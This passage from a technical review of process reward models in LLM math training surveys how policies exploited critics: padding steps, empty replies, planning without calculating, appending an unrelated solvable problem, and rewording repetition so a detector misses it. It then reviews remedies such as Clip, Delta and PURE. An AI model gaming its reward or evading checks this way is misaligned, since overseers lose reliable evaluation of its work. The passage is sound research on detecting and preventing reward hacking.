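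Such a string may still exist for Qwen, because the search behind the Qwen row mostly failed as an optimization. On the eight solutions used for the search, Qwen's average score was 0.658 with no string and 0.437 with the best 100-token string. The set-up was also harder than Skywork's. For Skywork, the string went after the solution, where the critic gives the score that counts. For Qwen, it went between the question and the solution, and it had to raise the score of the lowest-scoring step. Tiwari and colleagues credit the lowest-score rule for much of Qwen's resistance, so a developer who added up Qwen's step scores instead might not get the same protection.

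They also measured how quickly the score drops as the string changes. For Skywork 1.5B, the high-scoring region around the 100-token string was 2.2 times as large as the region around a random string. During training, a policy is more likely to reach a broad region by chance than a single exact string.

A policy in ordinary training would still have to find these strings. The researchers could read the critic's gradients, whereas the policy only learns the scores of text it has already written. Even if it gave each token of a particular 100-token string a probability of 10%, it would write the whole string once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts on average. Training could only reach such text through intermediate versions that are also rewarded. Adding these degenerate strings to failed attempts shows how badly a critic can be fooled, but not how often ordinary training would fool it. The same paper's training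 runs, covered in the next section, give more direct evidence on that.

### More samples, same critic

Search is a better guide to the mistakes a policy makes, because the candidates are the policy's own solutions. The simplest form of search is best-of-N.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out exactly which part of a critic's ranking matters as N grows. Rank all the solutions a policy might write to a problem by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the chance that a solution at rank u is correct. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

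V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the factor N·u^(N−1) gives more weight to the top ranks. With N = 64, 47% of the chosen solutions come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere, so that solutions with higher scores are less often correct than some with lower scores. A critic can be right about nearly all solutions and still have this fault among the highest-ranked ones, where it would hardly affect a benchmark that averages over all solutions.

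They looked for such downturns in a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt, across 65 pairings of a task with a reward model. Downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and answer in the normal way, no curve reliably turned down.

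The one clear failure in their original mathematics tests came when they hid the questions. With the Tulu reward model, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256. When they kept the question's place and masked only its content, the drop shrank to under 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. The unfamiliar format seems to have lowered accuracy more than the missing information did, which fits Xu and colleagues' result that critics work fairly well without the question.

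This is evidence against the idea that more selection soon makes things worse, but the reward models here score whole answers, not steps, and "correct" refers only to the final result. The tests also can't detect faults that only appear at larger N. If a critic's ranking is wrong only in the top 0.1%, best-of-32 picks from that region about 3% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that accuracy falls with larger N on some datasets and rises steadily on others.

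### Search guided step by step

A critic can also steer a solution while the policy is still writing it. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the critic scores the partial solutions, and the search continues only from the few that score highest. Repeating this at each step gives the critic many more chances to be wrong.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several such methods with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a Qwen policy and the same Qwen PRM as in the editing tests. Best-of-8 got 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% at best, and a greedy search that always kept the single best step got 71.6%. Letting the greedy search choose from 20 candidate steps instead of 6 did not help. At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the critic did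 not always rank a correct solution first when one was available.

The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect critic would show some of this decline, because the outcome is still open early in a solution. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike the PRM's training data, which is harder to explain that way.

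The gap can be much larger with many samples. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, search with a PRM was more than 20 points ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, it ended up nearly 30 points behind. These figures measure coverage, which is how often at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage favours repeated sampling because its solutions are independent, while solutions from a search may share their opening steps.

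The paper also has more direct evidence against the critic. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, valid partial solutions existed at some step and the critic ranked all of them too low to survive. Those searches used a critic trained only on final answers, though according to the paper PRMs should behave similarly. In all four settings tested, choosing the survivors partly at random made it more likely that a valid one got through. In the hardest two, the nearly random version improved the success rate of the selection step by 11.2 points. If the critic's mistakes were independent, its top eight candidates should do at least as well as eight random ones, so it is more likely that the top candidates resembled each other and failed together.

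*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such searches fail. It starts from regressional Goodhart's law and assumes that the critic's scores have independent, normally distributed noise and limited bias. Suppose the bias is zero, and one candidate that can still lead to the right answer has a true value two standard deviations of noise above that of its rivals. A rival will outscore it 8% of the time if there is one rival, 34% if there are ten and 59% if there are fifty. Because a greedy search can't return to a path it has dropped, a 2% risk of dropping the last good path at each step grows to 45% over 30 steps.

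This explains why step-by-step search is fragile, but not why adding candidates would make it worse, since more samples usually add good candidates as well as bad ones. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N never gets worse as N grows if the noise is independent and normal. A decline requires some other condition, such as thick-tailed noise, noise that is greater for bad solutions than for good ones, or a blind spot.

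Joo and Klabjan's remedy is aimed at blind spots. It assumes that similar partial solutions receive similar scoring errors, and chooses which ones to keep by maximizing

(sum of their scores) − B · √(qᵀKq)

where q marks the candidates kept, K records how similar each pair is, and B sets how much the search distrusts the critic. Five near-copies with high scores now count for less than five different candidates with slightly lower scores. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, and their method beat the other baselines in 14 of 16 settings. That is what one would expect if the critic's errors cluster, although keeping a varied set of candidates can help a search for other reasons too.

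### Features inside the critic

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, looked inside the critic to try to find what such errors have in common. In their example from a beam search, one step of a solution states that x is at least 5 and at most −5, and that y is at least 4 and at most −4. No numbers satisfy either condition, yet the PRM gave the step a score of 0.973, and the solution ended in a wrong answer.

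They trained sparse autoencoders on about 190,000 reasoning steps. These networks break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then labelled the steps that were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and marked as suspect any feature whose average activity differed strongly between those steps and all others. To correct a score, they set the suspect features to a range of values, ran the critic at each one, and averaged the results, weighted by how common each value was in the data. The corrected score no longer depends on how active those features were in the step.

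With the corrected scores, average accuracy over three policies and two PRMs rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. It rose in all twelve combinations of policy, PRM and benchmark, though the paper gives no margins of error. The correction lowered the scores of the wrong but highly rated steps by about 0.04 on average and left other steps almost unchanged. Altering randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The selected features therefore account for a small part of the scoring error. If the impossible step's score fell by the average amount, it would still be about 0.93.

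Song and colleagues describe these features as confounders, such as stylistic habits or step length, that annotators happened to favour but that are unrelated to correctness. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the group of "other" steps mixes correct work with errors that the critic caught. A feature could therefore stand out because it marks a type of mathematics on which the critic is weak. Comparing highly rated wrong steps with highly rated correct steps would separate the two explanations better. The difference matters for training because a policy can pick up a favoured phrase without changing its mathematics, whereas if the critic is weak on a type of mathematics, it would miss the policy's real errors there.

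## Training runs in which the policy exploited its process reward model

Researchers who attack a fixed critic choose the errors themselves, but in a training run the policy has to find them from the scores alone. Four research groups have described such runs in enough detail to show what their policies found. Gao and colleagues published the first in 2024. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) and *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) then reported runs with larger policies. Tiwari and colleagues carried out two training runs after their attacks on fixed critics.

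| Study | Policy | Critic | Training problems | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Scoring critic built from the same model, with automatic labels | MathInstruct | PPO |
| Cheng and colleagues | Three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters | 7B scoring critic trained on PRM800K | About 8,000 harder problems from MATH | RLOO |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Generative critics with 14 billion parameters | About 17,000 mathematics problems | GRPO |
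| Tiwari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Skywork 1.5B PRM in one run, Qwen 7B PRM in the other | AIME 2024 | GRPO |

RLOO and GRPO work much like PPO. They estimate the expected reward by sampling several solutions to the same problem and comparing each one with the rest of the group.

### Steps that add nothing

In the run by Gao and colleagues that ended in emoji, the reward settings strongly favored extra steps. A correct final answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six steps scoring 0.9 each, or 26 of the emptiest steps at 0.20 each, were worth more than solving the problem. On one problem, which asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the policy collected 146 points, which requires more than 140 steps.

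The starting model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems when it always picked the most likely next token. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the critic's scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data and fell further in later passes. When the model sampled tokens at random, accuracy fell much less after the first pass, from 16.8% to 14.7%. This suggests that the exploit took over the policy's most likely output first.

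The critic already rewarded padding before policy training began. When Gao and colleagues added nonsense steps to the end of correct solutions, or repeated a step from the middle, the total reward rose far above that of the original. They also trained a policy with a reward model that scored only whole solutions. That policy's accuracy was 30.6%, the same as when training used final answers alone, so the problem came from the step scores and the way the reward added them up.

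DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave up on PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it described in early 2025. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, and they cite it for the point that rewards from a neural network can lead to hacking during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, that DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards because they resist hacking. This was a practical judgment about which reward to use, and it doesn't show what errors a policy makes after training against a critic.

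### Valid steps that solve nothing

Cheng and colleagues asked why critics that are good at choosing among finished solutions do badly in training. Their own critic scored higher on ProcessBench than the other PRMs they compared, but training against it still led to three different exploits, depending on how they turned its scores into rewards.

The first exploit appeared under the usual rule, which credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The critic gave high scores to steps that planned the work and negative scores to wrong calculations, so the policy learned to plan without calculating. When asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12, the policy wrote seven steps with headings, such as converting cotangents to tangents and combining constant terms, but never computed a number. Two runs with this rule collapsed at training step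 25, including one in which a tenth of the problems came with known answers. By training step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the starting model.

The second exploit came from the baseline, the level of reward that counts as expected. In one version, the researchers subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from each step's score. If that average is 0.1, a solution whose scores add up to 0.5 nets 0.4 with one step and −0.5 with ten. The software started a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and turned each solution into one long step.

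The paper's example of such a solution is a serious attempt that also contains a real mistake. In a triangle with PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32, the policy had to find the median from Q, which has length 30. It put Q at the origin, P at (0, 34) and R at (32, 0), which makes QR 32 and PR about 47, and got a median of √545, or about 23. Cheng and colleagues show the solution as an example of formatting and don't give its score, so we can't tell whether the critic accepted it.

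In the third exploit, the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The critic scores only the text so far, so it cannot detect that nothing follows, and it gives a harmless opening a good score. This eventually happened in every experiment that relied on the critic alone, even when a solution was credited with roughly its lowest step score, although that rule delayed it considerably. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run with the lowest-score rule, hacking began at training step 270, when the critic's reward rose and the share of right answers fell sharply.

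Until then, training had gone well. That policy's best checkpoint averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, slightly more than the 48.3% from training on known answers. The critic's scores therefore helped for a good part of the run and did harm later, as in the overoptimization curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The 49.3% average doesn't reflect the later harm because it comes from the best checkpoint.

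In the first and third exploits, the output contains almost no false statements. Each step is acceptable, but the solution is missing. A critic that judges only whether steps are valid can't penalize work that the policy leaves out. The root lost in the division by x − 2 is also an omission, but it is much smaller and results from an invalid step.

### High scores on problems the policy cannot solve

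Tiwari and colleagues used the critic's score as the only reward. With the Skywork critic, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero and never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

The starting policy produced almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce. Nearly all of the rise in reward therefore had to come from wrong solutions that the critic scored higher, as with the 20 unsolvable problems in the earlier reweighting example.

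GRPO makes this worse. It turns each solution's reward r into

(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and uses the result to decide how strongly to reinforce the solution. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong solutions, and the critic gives four of them 0.10 and the other four 0.12. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the results are −1 and +1. Four wrong solutions that score 0 and four correct ones that score 1 would give exactly the same values. Tiny differences between wrong solutions can therefore push the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong. A program that checked final answers would have scored all eight at zero, and the problem would have had no effect on the update.

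With the Qwen critic, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The solution's only step contained no claim that could be wrong, so its lowest step score was high.

The Qwen critic was also the one that had resisted the search for high-scoring strings. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that resistance mostly to the lowest-score rule, but in training the same rule rewarded a policy for writing as little as possible. Gupta and Joshi use this case to argue that a verifier's performance before training does little to predict how well it will hold up during training.

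The Skywork run is more relevant to subtle errors. Tiwari and colleagues describe its output as elaborate but flawed reasoning, which would mean the policy was still attempting the problems and making mistakes that the critic accepted. They didn't count or classify those mistakes, but they did try to measure how much of the higher reward came from style.

### How much of the gain is style

For this test, the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, were reworded without changing the mathematics. The critic's score should stay about the same if the policy had learned better reasoning, but drop if it had learned phrases that the critic scores highly.

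| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

The calculation assumes that rewording alone doesn't lower a solution's score, but they didn't reword the starting policy's solutions to check. In their editing tests, rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 on average. However, those tests used ProcessBench solutions and the larger Skywork critic, and added strings shifted the scores of the smaller critic used here much more easily. If rewording lowers every solution's score by 0.05, the share due to learned style falls to 30%. If it instead lowers every score by about a quarter, the share is 26%.

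The share could also be higher than 43%, because rewording a sentence doesn't change the number of steps, their order or the layout. If the policy learned to write more steps, or to end by saying that it had checked the answer, the test would count either change as content.

A gain attributed to "content" can still come from incorrect reasoning. Unless the policy did far better on AIME 2025 than on its training problems, almost all of its solutions were wrong, so most of the surviving gain of 0.226 went to wrong solutions. That gain could come from plausible false steps or from a more impressive layout. The test shows that wording probably contributed a sizeable part of the increase, but it can't show whether subtle errors became more common.

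### A collapse within five updates

Cheng and colleagues recorded one collapse almost step by step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the lowest-score rule, doubled the critic's rewards, and used known answers for a tenth of the problems. Each training step updated the policy once on 512 solutions, eight for each of 64 problems.

They tracked how often solutions hit the length limit and how repetitive the solutions were. Their repetition measure takes pairs of positions in a text and finds how far the text continues identically from both. They called a solution highly repetitive if it scored above 0.2.

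| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 361 | Wrong solutions are longer and more repetitive than right ones. No right solution hits the length limit or is highly repetitive. |
| 361 | Some right solutions hit the limit or are highly repetitive. |
| 365 | Rewards and accuracy drop sharply. |
| Up to 380 | Length, cut-offs and repetition keep rising in both right and wrong solutions. |

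The whole change took five updates, based on 2,560 solutions. A solution counted as "right" if the program checking final answers accepted it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these long, repetitive solutions caused the collapse by reinforcing repetition in the policy. The critic had been trained on data without such repetition and did not flag these solutions.

The team then tried to block the exploit by giving these solutions a final-answer reward of 0 instead of 1, but this did little to prevent the collapse. According to the paper, the policy had learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The repetition measure compares exact text, so it could not detect this.

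This is direct evidence that an exploit can shift to a form that a detector misses when developers act on what the detector finds. But the detector was a simple text comparison, not the critic, and the exploit was still crude. The paper also doesn't report how common reworded repetition was before and after the change, so we can't tell whether the policy started to do it more or whether it was just the form that remained.

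The fix might also have failed because the repetitive correct solutions were an early symptom of a policy that was already breaking down. In that case, withholding their reward would not have helped, whether or not the policy evaded the measure.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar sequence, in which a fix for one crude exploit led to another. The model being trained was itself a critic that earned reward for resembling human critics. At first, the reward depended on how many of the human critics' points the model covered, and it wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized surplus points. Later in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward for resembling human critics rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to look for repetition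 first.

### Critics that write out their checks

Cheng and colleagues suggested that generative critics might detect the empty replies that their scoring critic accepted. Rahman and colleagues trained a policy against three generative critics of the same size. One gave only a final verdict on the solution, another gave a verdict on each step before the final one, and the third also wrote an explanation for each step. In the main runs, the reward was only the final verdict.

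Without limits on the format of solutions, all three runs failed. With the two step-level critics, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH and AIME problems fell almost to zero. With the verdict-only model, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed.

The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The critic wrote out its checks, but it checked the appended problem instead of the given one and passed the whole output.

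Rahman and colleagues then gave no reward to any output with more than one answer or with text after the answer. Under these rules, training with the critic that explains its verdicts produced a better policy than training with known answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.4% with that critic, 43.9% with known answers and 34.5% for the starting policy. AIME has so few problems that a single one can shift these figures, but averages over 16 samples per problem show a similar lead, 45.2% to 41.4%. The policy trained with the critic that gave step verdicts without explanations reached 44.1%.

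This is good evidence that training against a step-level critic doesn't have to end in collapse, at least over the length of these runs. But the share of errors that the critic misses could still have grown, as in the reweighting example with tied scores. Rahman and colleagues had known answers for their training problems, so they could have tested for this by comparing the share of wrong solutions that the critic accepted at the start and end of training.

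In another run, Rahman and colleagues used the step verdicts to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce, and the policy began to write longer and longer solutions. As the solutions grew, the critic marked only a few of their steps as wrong. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging long solutions accurately. If they are right, padding collects extra reward and also makes the critic less likely to catch real mistakes elsewhere in the solution. They don't report how many mistakes the critic missed.

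### The errors that nobody counted

Wang, Tian and colleagues distinguish hacks that amplify surface features, such as length and formatting, from those that fabricate reasoning. Most exploits in these runs are degenerate and have more to do with length, layout or saying nothing than with false reasoning. The Skywork run may belong in the second group, but the only evidence for this is a description.

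Crude exploits might dominate the record even if subtle errors also multiply. A reply such as "Thank you." can earn nearly the highest possible score, so it outscores any serious attempt with a weaker step. Once the policy writes only such replies, it makes no mathematical errors, and the run can't show whether subtle ones would have multiplied. Crude exploits are also easy to notice, because researchers track length, repetition and final answers. None of these measures reveals an unjustified step that leads to the right answer.

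The policies' weakness could bias the results in either direction. A policy that can't solve its training problems has little to gain from honest attempts, which favours degenerate output. But Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy can't exploit an error it is too weak to produce, and a plausible false proof takes more skill to write than a stock sentence. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. We therefore know little about how larger models or models from other families would behave.

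Training also failed when the policy could already solve a fair share of its problems, as in the runs by Gao and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi also list a run by Agrawal and colleagues in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on a PRM's scores, and its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

Whether a run fails can also depend on the random seed. In another study in the survey, researchers trained a policy ten times against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, changing only the seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The outcome of a single run is therefore weak evidence about a critic.

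Error rates measured before training don't fill the gap either. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier's rate of systematic errors can change during training as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false positives, and that nobody has measured this directly during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) moves toward such a measurement by using artificial tasks in which an exact verifier can score every output during training.

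*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to supplying the missing count for ordinary language tasks. Either a weak or a strong judge model graded answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger models checked the judge's decisions. The weak judge agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time and the strong one 92%. Gupta and Joshi report that, of the criteria the weak judge newly credited on medical questions, the panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. The strong judge showed no such trend, though the panel still rejected some of its new credits.

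The policy in this study probably got worse, although the rising share alone doesn't prove that the number of errors increased. Its evaluation score peaked at training step 200 with the weak judge but was still improving at the end of training with the strong judge.

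## Experiments that change how step scores become reward

In several of the failed runs, most of the critic's individual scores were defensible, because a planning step or a repeated line of correct algebra is harmless. The problem came from summing the scores, which Cheng and colleagues conclude is the main cause of hacking.

Suppose a critic scores three steps 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, correctly marking the last one as an error. If the policy appends five harmless steps that score 0.9 each, the sum of the scores rises from 1.2 to 5.7, even though the error is still there. The lowest score stays at −0.5. The critic scores the original three steps the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the formula that turns step scores into reward.

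Averaging doesn't fix this, because the padding lifts the average from 0.40 to 0.71. Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step, on solutions padded by repeating the last sentence. With enough repetitions, both remedies gave the padded solution a higher reward than the original.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two replacements. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score r and discards anything above zero:

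min(r − η, 0)

With η at 0.85, Clip gives the three steps rewards of 0, −0.05 and −1.35, and gives the padding 0. The critic's scores can now only lower the total reward, so each extra step risks a penalty and an empty solution avoids any penalty. Clip therefore depends on the reward for a correct answer to train the policy to finish its solutions.

*Delta* pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one, rₖ − rₖ₊₁. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets none because the answer check covers it. For a solution with K steps, the sum is

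(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + rₖ₋₁ = r₁

where the last term on the left is the score of the second-to-last step. The terms in between cancel, so the total is the first step's score, however long the solution is. Counting from any later step instead leaves that step's own score. Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score plus the reward for the answer.

The table shows accuracy on MATH for their small policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

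| Reward | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Final answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answers and summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Answers and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Answers and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The new formulas removed a 19-point loss but added very little beyond that. Across six policies, the combined rule beat rewarding final answers alone by 0.4 points on average when the model picked its most likely token and by 1.2 points when it sampled. The paper gives no margins of error.

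Gao and colleagues also standardized the step scores. Accuracy was a respectable 29.7% after two passes through the data but only 12.4% after five, so a bad formula can look safe in a short run.

### Paying for the worst step

PURE, the remedy from Cheng and colleagues, assigns the lowest step score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and gives later steps nothing.

In one of their training examples, the critic gave negative scores to four of a solution's nine steps, but the nine scores still added up to 2.54. Training on the summed scores therefore made the three planning steps at the start more likely and the calculations after them less likely. With PURE's weighting, every step became less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step fell the most.

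To avoid rewriting the training software, they approximate the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and low scores get most of the weight when the temperature T is small. In the example above, with T at 0.1, the weighted scores add up to −0.5 with or without padding. With T at 1, padding raises the total from −0.04 to 0.38, so the approximation only protects against padding if T is small enough. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1, the best of the three values they tested. However, the benchmark scores they list for 0.1 are identical to those of a run in their main results that used no known answers, so one of the two may be mislabelled.

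Other groups use similar rules. According to *The Imitation Game* (2026), taking the lowest step score is standard practice with PRMs. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) gives zero to every step after the first one marked incorrect, so padding after a detected error earns no step reward.

With the same critic, training on summed rewards collapsed at step 25, while training on the minimum held until step 270. This is good evidence that the formula matters, although the minimum only delayed the hacking. In their survey, Liu and colleagues put more of the blame on the critic, attributing severe hacking to noisy step scores, which may result from too few step-level annotations. The two explanations are compatible, since a sum can amplify small scoring errors that would have little effect on a minimum.

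Cheng and colleagues then added known answers for a tenth of the problems. The table shows the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on five benchmarks.

| Policy | Start | PRM only | Answers only | PRM, plus answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

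The mixture scores highest for all three policies, but its headline average of 53.3% depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems. The mixture scored 82.5% there and the other two runs 60%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averages 46.0%, the PRM alone 45.4% and answers alone 45.3%. The PRM's best-supported advantage is speed. Runs that used it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a 500-problem test.

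It is also unclear why so few known answers were enough. The policy has no evident way to tell which problems have known answers, so a right answer adds only about 0.1 to its reward on average. A stock sentence that scored 0.2 above the weakest step of an honest solution would still increase the reward more. Perhaps the known answers steer the policy away from such sentences before it learns to rely on them. If so, the protection might not last through a longer run, or one that gives the critic's scores more weight.

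### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A different approach is to let the critic guide learning while guaranteeing that it can't change which solutions are best. *Potential-based shaping*, an idea from 1999, does this by assigning a value Φ, the potential, to every stage of a task. Each step earns the change in potential:

γΦ(next stage) − Φ(current stage)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total is the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential is the same for every solution to a problem. If the final potential is fixed too, all solutions receive the same total, and shaping can't make one better than another. Delta also relies on cancellation, but what it leaves behind is a score that depends on what the policy wrote.

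A PRM's scores don't normally have this form. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) converts them by subtracting the solution's average score from each step's score. The scores 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5 become 0.5, 0.4 and −0.9, which add up to zero. With the five padding steps, the total is still zero. The critic can therefore shift credit between the steps of a solution, but the solution's total reward depends only on its answer. If the training algorithm uses only that total, the critic has no effect.

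The paper's second method, ADOPS, adjusts the critic's reward after checking the answer. It lowers the reward of a wrong solution that would otherwise match or beat the best correct one, and raises the reward of correct solutions whose steps scored poorly.

Forbes and colleagues tested the formulas on VersaPRM, a stored collection of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled 1 or −1. For each question, they found the solutions with the highest total reward.

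| Formula | Right answer, highest total | Wrong answer, highest total | Right answer, not highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 7.4% | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Scores minus their average | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |

Many more solutions tie for first place under Delta than under the original scores, which is why Delta looks worse in the middle column. Of the solutions in first place, 30% are wrong with the original scores and 21% with Delta. The zeros for the other two methods follow from the algebra. They confirm that the formulas behave as proved, but Forbes and colleagues didn't train a policy with those formulas.

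The proof for subtracting the average assumes a discount of 1. More importantly, both methods define the best policy by the verifiable reward, so any solution with the right answer counts as optimal, even if its steps are invalid. The guarantee keeps the critic from rewarding wrong answers, but also from making a valid derivation worth more than an invalid one with the same answer. ADOPS even raises the reward of a right answer when the critic has correctly flagged errors in its steps.

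### Right answers from invalid steps

How much this matters depends on how often flawed reasoning leads to right answers. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on final answers alone. Four annotators read its solutions and sorted the flaws in those with right answers into six types.

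| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Jumping to the right result without a derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
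| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The most common type is the same kind of error as the division by x − 2. In one *Miracle Step*, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the policy could already produce such answers without reasoning, so they had it answer directly and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, and for 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This fits memorization from earlier training, though they note that the link is only a correlation.

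Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. The researchers chose 32 questions for which all of the small policy's right answers had flawed reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 contained reasoning errors. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

An ordinary PRM may not help much. When the team tested critics on finding flawed solutions with right answers, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B had an F1 score of 0.38 out of 1, and their own critic, the Rubric Reward Model, scored 0.69. F1 combines how many flaws a critic finds with how often the flaws it reports are real. The Rubric Reward Model reads the solution with a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for that problem, writes an analysis, and marks the whole solution from 0 to 10. The marking scheme can require, for example, an explicit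 check of the conditions for a division.

They trained one policy on this mark and another on final answers, then had Gemini classify the flawed solutions with right answers.

| Type of flaw | Trained on answers | Trained on the rubric mark |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle Step | 175 | 50 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

The training runs in the previous section lacked counts like these. Three of the four error types became rarer, but irrelevant errors became more common, growing from 10% to 26% of the four types combined. Mang and colleagues attribute this to longer, more complete derivations, which leave more room for small slips. The rubric-trained policy also gets more answers right, so it has more chances to get one right despite a flaw. The critic might also be worse at catching irrelevant errors, in which case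 errors shifted toward a type it tends to miss. Detection rates for each type would help to separate these explanations, but the paper gives only overall rates.

The team denies that the longer solutions are reward hacking, because longer solutions were less likely to pass Gemini's check. But a policy that wrote longer, less reliable solutions to get higher rubric marks would produce the same pattern, so the relevant comparison is between length and the rubric mark.

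Gemini also wrote the marking schemes and graded the examples that trained the critic, so it isn't an independent judge. It agreed well with human annotators (an F1 of 0.90), but errors that both Gemini and the critic miss don't appear in the table. The critic could also be exploited, because 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

### Paying for the process only when the answer is right

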